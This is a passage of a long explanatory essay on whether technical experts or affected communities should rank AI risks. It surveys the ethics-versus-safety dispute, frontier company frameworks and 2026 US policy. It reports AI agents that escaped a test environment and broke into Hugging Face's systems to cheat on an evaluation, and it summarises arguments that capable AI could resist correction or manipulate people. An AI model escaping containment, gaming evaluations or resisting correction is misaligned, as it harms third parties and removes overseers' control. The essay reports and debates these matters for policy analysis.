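# Who should set priorities for AI risk: technical experts, affected communities and the dispute over representation

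## What is the argument about, and how did it begin?

Researchers, companies, governments and campaigners disagree about which harms from artificial intelligence (AI) deserve attention first, and about who should decide. Some point to harms that AI systems already cause, mostly to people with little power to object, and doubt that the systems' makers can judge those harms. Others warn that far more capable systems could kill vast numbers of people or escape human control, and argue that judging this risk requires technical knowledge. Still others suspect that each ranking serves the interests of whoever proposes it.

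The *builders* are the people who design, train and release machine learning systems (programs that learn patterns from data), and the companies that employ them. *AI risk specialists* study harms from AI for a living, whether or not they build anything. They include, for example, a sociologist who interviews benefit claimants about a fraud-detection program and a mathematician who works on ways to control future systems. An *affected community* is a group whose members bear the consequences of an AI system, usually without having helped design it. Harm is *distributional* when it falls more heavily on some groups than on others, as with biased refusals of credit.

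*Catastrophic risk* is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or the collapse of major institutions. *Existential risk* is a narrower term for the chance of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. But Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) note in *Views on AI aren't binary* that people who work on present harms use "existential" more broadly, for threats to the existence of a particular person or community.

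The argument is mainly between two research communities. *AI ethics* centres on fairness, accountability and harms from systems already in use. *AI safety* centres on preventing failures and misuse of increasingly capable systems, including catastrophic ones. Häggström (2024), a mathematician who says his sympathies lie with AI safety, calls the difference mostly one of emphasis in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*. The names are imperfect. Longtermism, a view associated with AI safety on which people in the far future count as much as people alive now, is a position in ethics, and biased policing is surely a safety issue for the people arrested. The older labels "near-term" and "long-term" are worse. Bristow and colleagues observe that bias will be around for a long time, and Häggström wants to abandon "long-term" because many experts expect the decisive advances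 within years.

Priorities matter because resources are limited. A foundation that pays for a study of biased hiring software cannot spend the same grant on tests for dangerous capabilities. Regulators have limited time, trained researchers are few, and newspapers and legislatures take up only a few technology issues at a time. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) told their field to consider "our research time and effort a valuable resource" and to spend it where the benefits would reach the most marginalised people. People also disagree about whether attention to one kind of harm reduces attention to the other.

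### Three questions inside one dispute

The argument over whether experts or the people harmed should set priorities for AI risk combines three separate questions: who knows most about the harms, whose values should determine their relative importance, and who is entitled to decide.

Suppose a regulator can fund only one new team, either to police software that wrongly cuts off benefits for 10,000 claimants a year or to inspect advanced models for a fault that might lead to a million deaths. If the chance of that disaster is one in a thousand, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths; if it is one in a million, the expected toll is one. People who understand how the models work can help estimate that chance. Judging the harm done by the benefits software also takes knowledge, and claimants and their advisers may know better than any engineer how often it goes wrong and what happens to a household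 when it does.

This knowledge doesn't determine how many lost benefits matter as much as one expected death, or whether a loss matters more when it falls on someone already poor. Two people could agree on every probability in the example and still fund different teams because they answer these questions of value differently. Bristow and colleagues attribute part of the dispute to such differences. In their view, AI safety research mainly reflects the utilitarian aim of protecting the greatest number of people, including future generations, while AI ethics research reflects egalitarian values or prioritarian ones, which give extra weight to the worst off.

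Even if technical experts and affected communities also agreed on values, someone would still have to approve the budget. The right to do so might come from an election, the law, ownership of the system or being among those who live with the result. A surgeon knows more about an operation than the patient does, but still needs the patient's consent. The comparison is limited, because a patient consents to an operation on one body, while a decision about AI affects millions of people at once. Equally, a right to be consulted about a risk does not make anyone's estimate of that risk accurate.

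Public statements in this dispute slide between the three questions all the time, and the events of 2020 to 2023 supply plenty of examples.

### How the quarrel formed

On 2 December 2020 Timnit Gebru, co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, announced on Twitter that the company had forced her out. She was already well known for research showing that facial recognition was less accurate for women and people of colour. The dispute was over a new paper, "Stochastic Parrots", which appeared at a conference the following March. MIT Technology Review described the paper in *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020).

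"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" was about large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict which words are likely to come next. A "stochastic parrot" is a program that stitches words together by probability, without any reference to meaning. The phrase became famous, but much of the paper's argument does not depend on it and can be accepted by a reader who thinks that current systems do understand language. Bender and colleagues argued that anyone who weighs the risks of language technology against its benefits must remember that "they do not accrue to the same people". Training the models uses a great deal of energy, and climate change reaches the poorest communities first. They asked whether it is fair that people in the Maldives, which is likely to be under water by 2100, should suffer the environmental damage from ever larger English models when nobody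 is building comparable ones for their language, Dhivehi. The training text comes from the internet, where the views of dominant groups are over-represented, so the models absorb those groups' prejudices, and the resulting harm falls mostly on everyone else.

Google and Gebru gave different accounts of her departure. Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, wrote to staff that the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication", that it ignored relevant research on energy efficiency and bias, and that the team had allowed only one day for internal review. He said that Gebru had offered to resign unless Google met certain conditions, and that the company had accepted. Gebru said that Google had fired her after she wrote to an internal email list accusing the company of paying lip service to diversity. Fortune (2020) reported that her managers called the message "inconsistent with the duties of a manager".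 More than 1,400 Google employees and 1,900 other people signed a letter of protest. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, said that reviewers had always checked his own papers for sensitive disclosures and never for the quality of the literature review. His experience casts some doubt on Dean's stated reason but doesn't prove that Google had a different one.

This episode was a conflict between researchers who described the risks of a product and a company whose business depended on products of that kind, not between AI ethics and AI safety. It also raised a lasting question about who understands these systems. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington and the paper's joint first author, told MIT Technology Review that "the people building the things can't actually get their arms around the data". If she was right, people can build a system without knowing what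 is in it. The published version lists four names, including "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether", a thin disguise for Margaret Mitchell, who had also overseen ethical AI research at Google.

The picture of two rival communities reached a wide readership in August 2022, when Vox published the journalist Kelsey Piper's *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers* (Piper, 2022). Piper described teams working on privacy and on biased systems, such as those that refuse women a credit limit they would grant to an identically qualified man. A smaller number of other teams worked on *alignment*, the problem of getting increasingly powerful systems to do what people actually want. In a passage that a Seton Hill University blog (2023) reproduced, she granted that present systems were "in a sense, 'stupid'" and did harm mostly by copying the faults in their data or through deliberate misuse.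 But she argued that they would not stay stupid, because so many people were working to make them smarter. Piper also wrote that the two groups were often working on similar problems, but this point spread less widely than the word "factions". Three months later the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had recently joined OpenAI to work on safety, told an audience in Texas that the two communities "despise each other". Häggström considers this remark exaggerated but not baseless.

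The dispute became openly hostile in March 2023, soon after OpenAI released its model GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), asking every AI laboratory to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. The letter asked whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation, and insisted that "such decisions must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". It eventually gathered more than 31,000 signatures. Its list of supporting research began with "Stochastic Parrots".

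On 31 March, Gebru, Mitchell and their co-authors criticised the letter for which their paper had been cited, in a statement published through the DAIR Institute (2023), the research organisation Gebru had founded after leaving Google. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, including systems for marking synthetic media, and noted that they had made these proposals themselves two years earlier. They called the rest "fearmongering and AI hype" that drew attention to imaginary digital minds and away from exploited workers, appropriated data and the concentration of power in a few hands. Mitchell made a similar point in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

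Despite their difference in tone, both texts oppose letting technology executives decide alone, and both call for binding rules. They disagree about who should take the executives' place. The pause letter asked laboratories and "independent experts" to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would oversee, and asked governments to step in if the laboratories would not stop. Gebru, Bender and their co-authors objected that academics enjoying an "AI summer" were themselves "largely financially beholden to Silicon Valley". They wrote that the people most affected "should have a say in this conversation", and named immigrants who face automated border controls, workers traumatised by filtering the output of generative systems, artists whose work companies had taken, and gig workers. They did not explain how these people would exercise their say or who would speak for them.

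On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic; leaders of Meta had not signed.

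The organisers headed the release "Top AI Scientists Warn". This again mixes the three questions. Computer scientists have some authority on whether the risk is real, but "should be a global priority" ranks that risk against everything else the world could spend its effort on. The signatories did include philosophers, economists and scholars of pandemics and nuclear technology, and the release cited a poll in which 61 percent of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future, but the statement's authority came mainly from the computer scientists. The release also called it "crucial" to address harms "already being felt across the world", but the sentence people signed, which was what newspapers printed, didn't mention them. A preamble, which DW quoted in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), explained that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe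 risks and that a short statement might help. The same day, the Los Angeles Times asked in *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) whether the warning was a marketing ploy.

### Who was in the room at Bletchley

The dispute had been about words until the British government convened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, when it became a dispute about who was invited. The summit was to discuss "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. In its *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the government promised an "inclusive debate" beforehand, but reserved the event itself for a small number of countries, academics, civil society representatives and companies who had "already done thinking in this area". Matt Clifford, one of the planners, said there would be around 100 attendees, citing the size of the building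 and the wish for a focused meeting, as UKTN reported in *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023).

Two days before the summit opened, more than 100 organisations and individuals sent an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. The Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British unions, organised it with two campaign groups, Connected by Data and Open Rights Group. Cantwell-Corn (2023) announced the letter for Connected by Data in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*. In the full text, published by the TUC, the signatories complained that the summit had marginalised the "communities and workers most affected by AI" and was "overly focused on speculation" about remote dangers from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". They wrote that for millions of people the harm was already here,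 and meant "being fired from your job by algorithm" or being unfairly profiled for a loan.

The letter argued for including the missing voices on two grounds. It said that including them would ensure that policymakers "get the full picture", which is an argument about knowledge. It also said they deserved an "equal seat at the table", which is an argument about entitlement and would hold even if they had nothing new to report.

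The letter called civil society's involvement in the summit "selective and limited", which fits the record better than saying it was shut out. The UK government's list of attendees, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), contains 46 academic and civil society bodies and 40 from industry, but no trade union. Half of the industry organisations had their headquarters in the United States, by the count in UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023). The list also includes professional critics of AI, such as the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased systems, as well as the AI Now Institute and the Mozilla Foundation, both of which the letter's organisers named among their own supporters.

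In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the European Union called fairness, bias and privacy "critically important" and warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, but their programme of joint work concerns frontier risk. In a speech on the summit's opening day, the American vice-president, Kamala Harris, extended the word "safety" to the "full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity to threats to individuals and the most vulnerable groups. Some of those she meant to include were wary. One was Chen, then policy director of Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of technology. In *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* (2023), he warned that once every harm counts as a safety problem, the only remedies left are audits, standards and reports, and nobody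 asks about the surveillance and the weakened position of workers that make AI profitable.

### Why many researchers reject the two camps

By the end of 2023, "AI ethics versus AI safety" had become a common headline. Many of the people it was supposed to describe dislike it, though not always for the same reasons.

Bristow and colleagues call the division a "false binary". People in both communities want regulation, distrust the companies' commitment to responsibility, and worry that design flaws built into the technology now will be hard to reverse. Many other positions fit neither side, including those of security professionals, open-source developers, investors who want faster progress, and researchers from the countries where most of the world's population lives. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) describes three factions, and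 Häggström thinks the tension can't be understood without a third pole, the accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible. Individuals and organisations also take up concerns from both sides. A week before Bletchley, the Future of Life Institute, sponsor of the pause letter, joined the youth group Encode Justice in calling for American laws against both present harms and emerging threats. Bristow and colleagues rely on published statements and cases like this one, which show that mixed positions exist but not how common they are.

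Bender rejects the picture from the opposite direction. In a July 2023 post quoted by OODA Loop, she called talk of a "schism" between the two groups ahistorical. A schism requires earlier unity, and the history that Bristow and colleagues give supports her on this point, since in many cases the two groups had had little contact. AI ethics grew out of work on algorithmic bias, critical theory and the social study of science. AI safety goes back to mid-twentieth-century problems of control, and many of its current members came from a community already committed to reducing existential risk.

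Bristow and two colleagues treat the disagreement as real and argue that it stems from different estimates of how likely people are to one day build autonomous systems they cannot control. Many in AI safety think this will happen eventually if the technology keeps developing, while many in AI ethics think the probability is negligible for the foreseeable future. Views about urgency, money and even the other side's good faith tend to follow from that estimate. Feelings ran so high in 2024 that Bristow and colleagues withheld some of their references to protect individuals and thanked none of their helpers by name.

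## Who sets AI risk priorities today?

Companies choose which dangers to test their models for, governments choose what their institutes study, foundations choose which researchers to pay, and legislatures choose which harms to outlaw. Each choice puts some harms ahead of others, usually without anyone announcing it, and nobody keeps an official ranking of AI risks. In late 2026, a few company executives and a few officials around President Donald Trump made the choices about the most capable models in the United States, where most of the leading developers are based.

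### Companies and their frameworks

AI developers have the most direct say, because they decide what to look for in a model before anyone outside the company has seen it. Leading developers publish *safety frameworks*, documents in which a company names the dangerous abilities it will test for and the precautions it will take if it finds them. Each company writes its own framework and can change it. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

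In *Who Is AI Risk For?* (2026), Jenny Domino, a doctoral candidate at Harvard Law School, and Jen Weedon, who researches and teaches at Columbia University, argue that such lists are never neutral. They accept that a company needs a common vocabulary to coordinate its staff and satisfy regulators. But they argue that everyone else also learns from a published framework which risks count, and that how risk is defined determines who gets to act. Defining a risk as a property of a model leaves it to people who can test and modify models, while defining it as something that happens to a person means somebody has to ask who was responsible and what that person is owed.

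Domino and Weedon's main example is an incident from the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to cheat on an evaluation. Press reports described a "rogue" agent, but Domino and Weedon point out that people had made several of the design decisions that led to the breach. They add that the independent investigators described those decisions but treated governance as outside their scope. OpenAI later acknowledged that an internal team had noticed an agent from the experiment reaching the internet in May. The company then said it would revisit its framework.

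The companies can still be right about the dangers they list. A model that can break into another firm's computers is dangerous no matter who defines danger, and people without access to the model will struggle to find out whether it can do this. Domino and Weedon's criticism applies to what the lists leave out, and to the same company deciding what belongs on the list, looking for it and reporting what it found.

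### Governments, funders and international panels

The American government examines new models mainly through a voluntary process. Trump was due to sign an executive order on the subject on 21 May 2026, with technology executives attending, but he cancelled the event. Fortune (2026) reported that he disliked the text and did not want to endanger the American lead over China. A draft that Politico published the next day would have given the government 90 days to review a powerful model. The order he signed soon afterwards, without a ceremony, allows 30. A consultant cited by PPC Land, a trade news site, attributes the delay to industry pressure, including from the venture capitalist David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. That is one man's account, but nobody disputes that the companies were close to the process.

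Officials can also act without the companies' agreement. After Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June, the government issued an export control directive that led the company to suspend access. Officials cited a possible *jailbreak*, a way around a model's safeguards, that could give users access to its cyberattack capabilities. Anthropic disputed this, and the government later lifted the restrictions. Domino and Weedon complain that officials never set out a clear process or standard of evidence, a complaint that would be familiar to people whose benefits a program has wrongly stopped.

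Ministers can set priorities by deciding what a public institute works on. When the British government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute's staff, mostly technical specialists and civil servants, work within that remit. Private funders also set priorities. The donors and staff of Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025), the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety research, decide which risks it pays people to study. Most of the money it spends comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

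The international bodies have more formal membership rules but less power. Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence that grew out of the Bletchley summit. About 30 governments, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD nominate the members of its advisory panel, and independent researchers write the text. The UN General Assembly created a separate Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity. The secretary-general proposes them after an open call, considering expertise and regional and gender balance, and the Assembly appoints them. These rules bring in scientists from countries that have no leading AI company, but not gig workers or content moderators, because members must have expertise. Neither panel can oblige a company or a government to do anything.

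Elected legislators have the strongest claim to rank harms on everyone's behalf, but in Washington they have made little use of it. Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill that would ban superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human abilities, and set up government oversight, according to TMZ's *President Donald Trump Reveals Super Intelligence Force Staff* (2026). Congress had passed no general law on frontier models by the autumn, so the public argument about their risks took place elsewhere.

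### The employees' letter and Amodei's essay

On 28 July 2026, a week after the Hugging Face disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that companies might soon automate AI research, and that AI systems could then improve faster than anyone's capacity to understand or control them. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for slowing down, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

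The list of signatories had 1,134 entries that day, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy saved by the GitHub user akrolsmir (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). The number soon passed 1,200. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies.

Only a small minority of employees at three leading AI companies signed the open letter, though others may agree with it. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), reproduces a count by Andrew Trask, who divided the signatures from each company by its staff on LinkedIn. About 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's, or 4 percent of the three together. LinkedIn headcounts are rough and include people who have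 nothing to do with research, and the signatories were far more senior than the average employee. Nearly half of all the signatures came from Anthropic. SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's xAI, was conspicuously missing.

The wording also makes it hard to tell which risks mattered most to the thousand insiders who signed the request to government. They wrote of "emerging risks", a phrase that covers both last week's security breach and the end of humanity. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, accused them of playing down the danger. He wrote that experts disagree about whether the chance of destroying civilisation is between 2 and 20 percent or above 90, and that if engineers disagreed in that way about a bridge, the authorities would close it at once. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was "maximally ambiguous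 on purpose" but thought this was right, because a blunter text would have won fewer signatures.

They also did not say who would decide to slow AI development. They wrote that "industry, government, and society at large" might need the option to buy time, but the only institution they addressed was the US government. One signatory, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, went further in his own comment. He wrote that democratic processes should settle the pace of progress, and that this is impossible while the public and policymakers lack the information to judge it. His comment implies that AI developers have a duty to share what they know so that others can decide.

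Amodei set out his own plan in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that a slowdown had made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He had changed his mind for two reasons. AI was now helping to build its successors, at Anthropic and elsewhere, and in the Hugging Face incident a swarm of agents had attacked targets that nobody had assigned to them. He feared that within six to twelve months, agents like these might be able to seize control of the whole internet through a lasting botnet (a network of hijacked computers), and that the damage might reach hundreds of billions of dollars. This is one well-placed person's forecast, and he offered it as a worry, without a calculation to support it.

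He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, the same continuing access that an employee has, so that they can check whether the company keeps its promises and can report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
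3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

Amodei compared the embedded evaluators with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The comparison slightly overstates the evaluators' power, because bank supervisors work for the state and have legal authority. METR has only the access that a company grants it, unless governments make the arrangement compulsory, which Amodei also wants. He also wrote that "society must have a say in how this technology is used", and he counted time for public deliberation among the benefits of going slower. In his three steps, though, only company leaders, evaluators and governments act.

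### The White House accord

The administration did not want to go slower, and Trump threatened the companies with criminal and regulatory action if they tried. Then, on 29 September, he invited their leaders to lunch and signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" with six of them: Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Musk for xAI. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists others who attended without signing, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD. All seven signatories, including Trump, were men. The same day, Trump ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its documents.

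In the one-page accord, each company promises internal controls on its models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor to assess them, and a board committee to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems. The companies will also meet regularly to set standards. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* says the controls should cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and models that hack into systems by themselves. That list does not include discrimination, surveillance or working conditions.

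Three of the four layers are therefore part of the company, and the signatories did not settle how independent the outside auditor would be. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) noted that the text does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply, and that it contains no penalties. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) also reported that he planned a committee of about ten people to watch over the effort and would name someone to oversee the agreement after consulting the industry. Amodei told reporters that the mechanism for addressing the risks was "still under discussion".

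Five days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force of four officials, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The other members are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and a former Uber executive; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office and was previously a managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. All four have law degrees, according to the biographies in Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. None is an AI researcher, and none comes from a group that campaigns about AI's harms. Neither technical experts nor affected communities are in charge of this body, although people who argue over which of the two should set priorities tend to assume that one of them is.

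The officials rank risks differently from either research community. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* quotes Clayton telling the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high." Trump said at the signing that whoever wins super intelligence wins, and that there would probably be no second place. These officials put the risk of losing a race with China first, and they judge both present harms and possible catastrophes partly by whether dealing with them would make the country lose its lead.

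### Who had no part in it

Domino and Weedon published their article on 23 September, after Amodei's essay and six days before the accord. They objected that warnings from company leaders had filled public discussion with imagined future catastrophes, and asked what AI was already doing to people and their rights. The accord closely fits their description, since it deals with how models behave and gives people harmed by them no way to complain or get compensation.

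In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, published on 12 October, Mackenzie Austin (2026) raises the procedural objection that a handful of executives and officials are making decisions of enormous consequence in private meetings. The article opens with Altman's remark that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI and for people's freedom to use it. Altman knows a great deal about what his models can do, but how many bad things are worth accepting is a question of value, and as Austin writes, nobody elected him to answer it.

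Trump, by contrast, won an election, and presidents may lawfully appoint task forces. Austin objects to how the officials used their authority. The FTC had opened an inquiry into AI's possible harms to consumers weeks before the lunch. Ferguson attended the signing, revealed the inquiry the next morning, and within days had joined the Force that manages the government's relations with the companies he was investigating. The accord appears to let the companies coordinate on safety, which they had feared would break competition law. Austin suspects that the administration will tolerate the coordination it likes and keep the option of prosecuting any attempt to slow down. That is a guess about motives, but the arrangement does leave officials free to do this without a vote or a published rule. The FTC inquiry is the only one of these measures that starts from harm to ordinary users.

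Austin is no more satisfied with the companies' alternative. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they will fund, to coordinate pre-release tests and incident reports. They have modelled it on the private body that regulates American stockbrokers, but no federal agency would oversee it. The stockbrokers' regulator answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which Clayton once chaired.

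Austin cites polls as evidence that the public wants something else. In them, 57 percent of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation, 63 percent a pause in AI development and data-centre construction, and 86 percent independent safety standards even if they slowed progress. These figures count against the administration's position on speed. They are weaker evidence that the public and the builders are on opposite sides, because the employees who signed the July letter also wanted the means to slow down. Polls about pace also don't measure which harms people would deal with first.

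Similar complaints come from outside the United States. In March 2026, Upreti and the Indian member of parliament Patra wrote in *Society bears AI risks. It must have a say in AI governance* that private firms hold the technical knowledge while the public bears the risk. They want communities to audit AI systems under real conditions and the public to see the decisions made before any code is written, such as which tasks are worth automating and whose errors are tolerable.

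The administration has promised some consultation. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the Super Intelligence Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, and is to reach out to consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies. That would put the report in early February 2027. Trade unions are not on the list, though a union might count as a public interest group. If the promise holds, four officials will hear from the listed groups and then write the report themselves.

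In November, Amodei (2026) outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed that the law should require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators, set speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human control, and pace the frontier as a whole. He added that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. A statute would partly meet Austin's objection, since elected members would debate it in public and courts could enforce it. It would do less to address Domino and Weedon's concerns, because all five proposals concern the development of frontier models. Amodei also opposes broad *preemption*, a federal law that would stop states from making their own AI rules, as thezvi noted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Without it, state legislatures could keep acting against harms that his outline does not cover.

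## Do present harms and catastrophic risks compete for priority?

Present harms and catastrophic risks compete only when they draw on the same money, staff or attention, or when a measure against one makes the other worse. A state ban on biased hiring software, for example, need not interfere with congressional rules for frontier models. Researchers have begun to test how often such conflicts occur. Which should come first when a choice is unavoidable is a separate question, and there are serious arguments for either order.

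### The case for present harms

When a faulty program cuts off a claimant's benefits, she is harmed regardless of how AI develops later. Investigators can find her, trace the fault and check whether a repair has worked. Journalists did much of this work in the Dutch child benefit scandal and in the case of COMPAS, an American program that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) cites both cases. Such harms also tend to fall on people who already had little money or power. The case for putting present harms first is that society owes these people a remedy now and has the means to provide one.

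Three university researchers and a Google vice-president published *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* in the magazine Noema in July 2023. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and their colleagues pointed out that governments pass only so many laws a year and that academics cannot study every danger at once. Forecasts also become less reliable the further ahead they reach. An asteroid could wipe out humanity, yet governments spend relatively little on deflecting one, because a strike is improbable and other problems are more pressing. Richards and his co-authors objected to making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war, as the Center for AI Safety's statement had asked, but they did not want research on it to stop.

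Certainty is a reason to trust an estimate of harm but doesn't make the harm larger, so a regulator who can fund only one team might still reasonably choose to inspect advanced models. The asteroid comparison also depends on a low probability that astronomers can estimate from a long record of past impacts, and there is no such record for AI catastrophes.

Defenders of present harms can answer that money achieves more when it is spent on a problem people understand. A team that corrects a benefits program can measure the improvement, while a team that tries to prevent a loss of control may spend years on the wrong problem. They can also say that a person whom an institution has wronged has a claim on it that a hypothetical victim does not yet have, however many such victims there might be. The second reply is stronger, but few people would leave a million others exposed to a one-in-ten chance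 of death until every wrongful benefits decision had been corrected. Once the numbers matter at all, the two sides have to argue about how likely a catastrophe is.

### The case for catastrophe

The main reason for putting catastrophic risks first is that a catastrophe could kill so many people and could not be undone. A benefits agency that wrongly stops payments can restore them and change the program once it discovers the mistake, but nobody could reverse human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. People who believe in duties to future generations will also count the lives that would never begin, but the deaths of everyone now alive are enough to support the argument.

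*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes two routes to extinction. In the first, somebody uses AI to make a weapon, such as a pathogen deadlier and more contagious than any in nature, or causes a disaster by accident. In the second, an AI system pursues a goal that conflicts with human survival. Designers find it hard to specify exactly what they want, as King Midas did when he wished for everything he touched to turn to gold. Staying in operation and acquiring resources help a system achieve almost any goal, so a capable system may resist correction without any malice. If it is also far better than people at planning and persuasion, they may be unable to stop it. Humanity would then have had only one chance to get the design right, so it would be too late to act if people waited for a catastrophe as proof of the danger.

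*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay by a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, replies to a Nature editorial that had urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". It appeals to a view common among risk managers, that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it must be before they can ignore it. The author also asks why anyone should have to choose between short-term and long-term risks.

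Richards and colleagues compare the case for prioritizing catastrophic risk to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so avoiding hell outweighs every other concern. The comparison is unfair because the case for prioritizing catastrophic risk depends on neither infinite losses nor tiny probabilities. At a probability of 2 percent, the lowest figure in Nate Soares's summary of expert opinion, a large but finite loss is enough to justify concern, and people insure their houses against smaller risks. The critics' stronger objection is that nobody knows whether 2 percent is right. The philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024) notes in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that statistical methods have little reliable data to work with when an event has no precedent.

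Another objection is that catastrophic risks are too remote for anyone to prepare for usefully. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) quotes the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who compared worrying about them to worrying about overpopulation on Mars before anyone has set foot there. Amodei later accepted part of this objection for the models of 2023 but not for those of 2026, when the agents that broke into Hugging Face gave researchers a real case to study.

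Richards and his co-authors also expected plenty of warning. They argued that AI systems depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs, so a superintelligent system would have reason to keep humanity alive until machines ran the whole economy. They thought each step in that direction would be a checkpoint at which people could call a halt. Swoboda and colleagues agree that there will be important checkpoints, but they put little trust in any that come after a superintelligent system exists, since it could make money on financial markets or manipulate people into helping it. The two groups are closer than they sound, because a checkpoint protects people only if someone recognises it and has the power to stop, and this is much of what those who put catastrophe first want governments to prepare for.

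Justice can be a reason to put catastrophic risks first, although it is more often cited as a reason to prioritise present harms. A catastrophe short of extinction, such as an engineered pandemic or a long power grid failure, would probably do the most damage where hospitals have no generators, households have no savings and governments can't borrow. Bender and her co-authors reasoned similarly about climate change. The argument doesn't extend to extinction, which would spare nobody, and it doesn't show that poor people would choose to spend money on prevention. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* repeats one co-author's complaint that wealthy parties in the global North use existential risk in a way that minimises future suffering "while remaining ignorant of actual suffering".

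### What "near-term" and "long-term" mix up

Both arguments concern how certain a harm is and how severe. Yet people usually name the two sides after dates, as "near-term" and "long-term". Prunkl and Whittlestone, then at Oxford and Cambridge, found four different contrasts inside this pair of labels:

- *capabilities*: whether a problem comes from current systems or from much more advanced ones;
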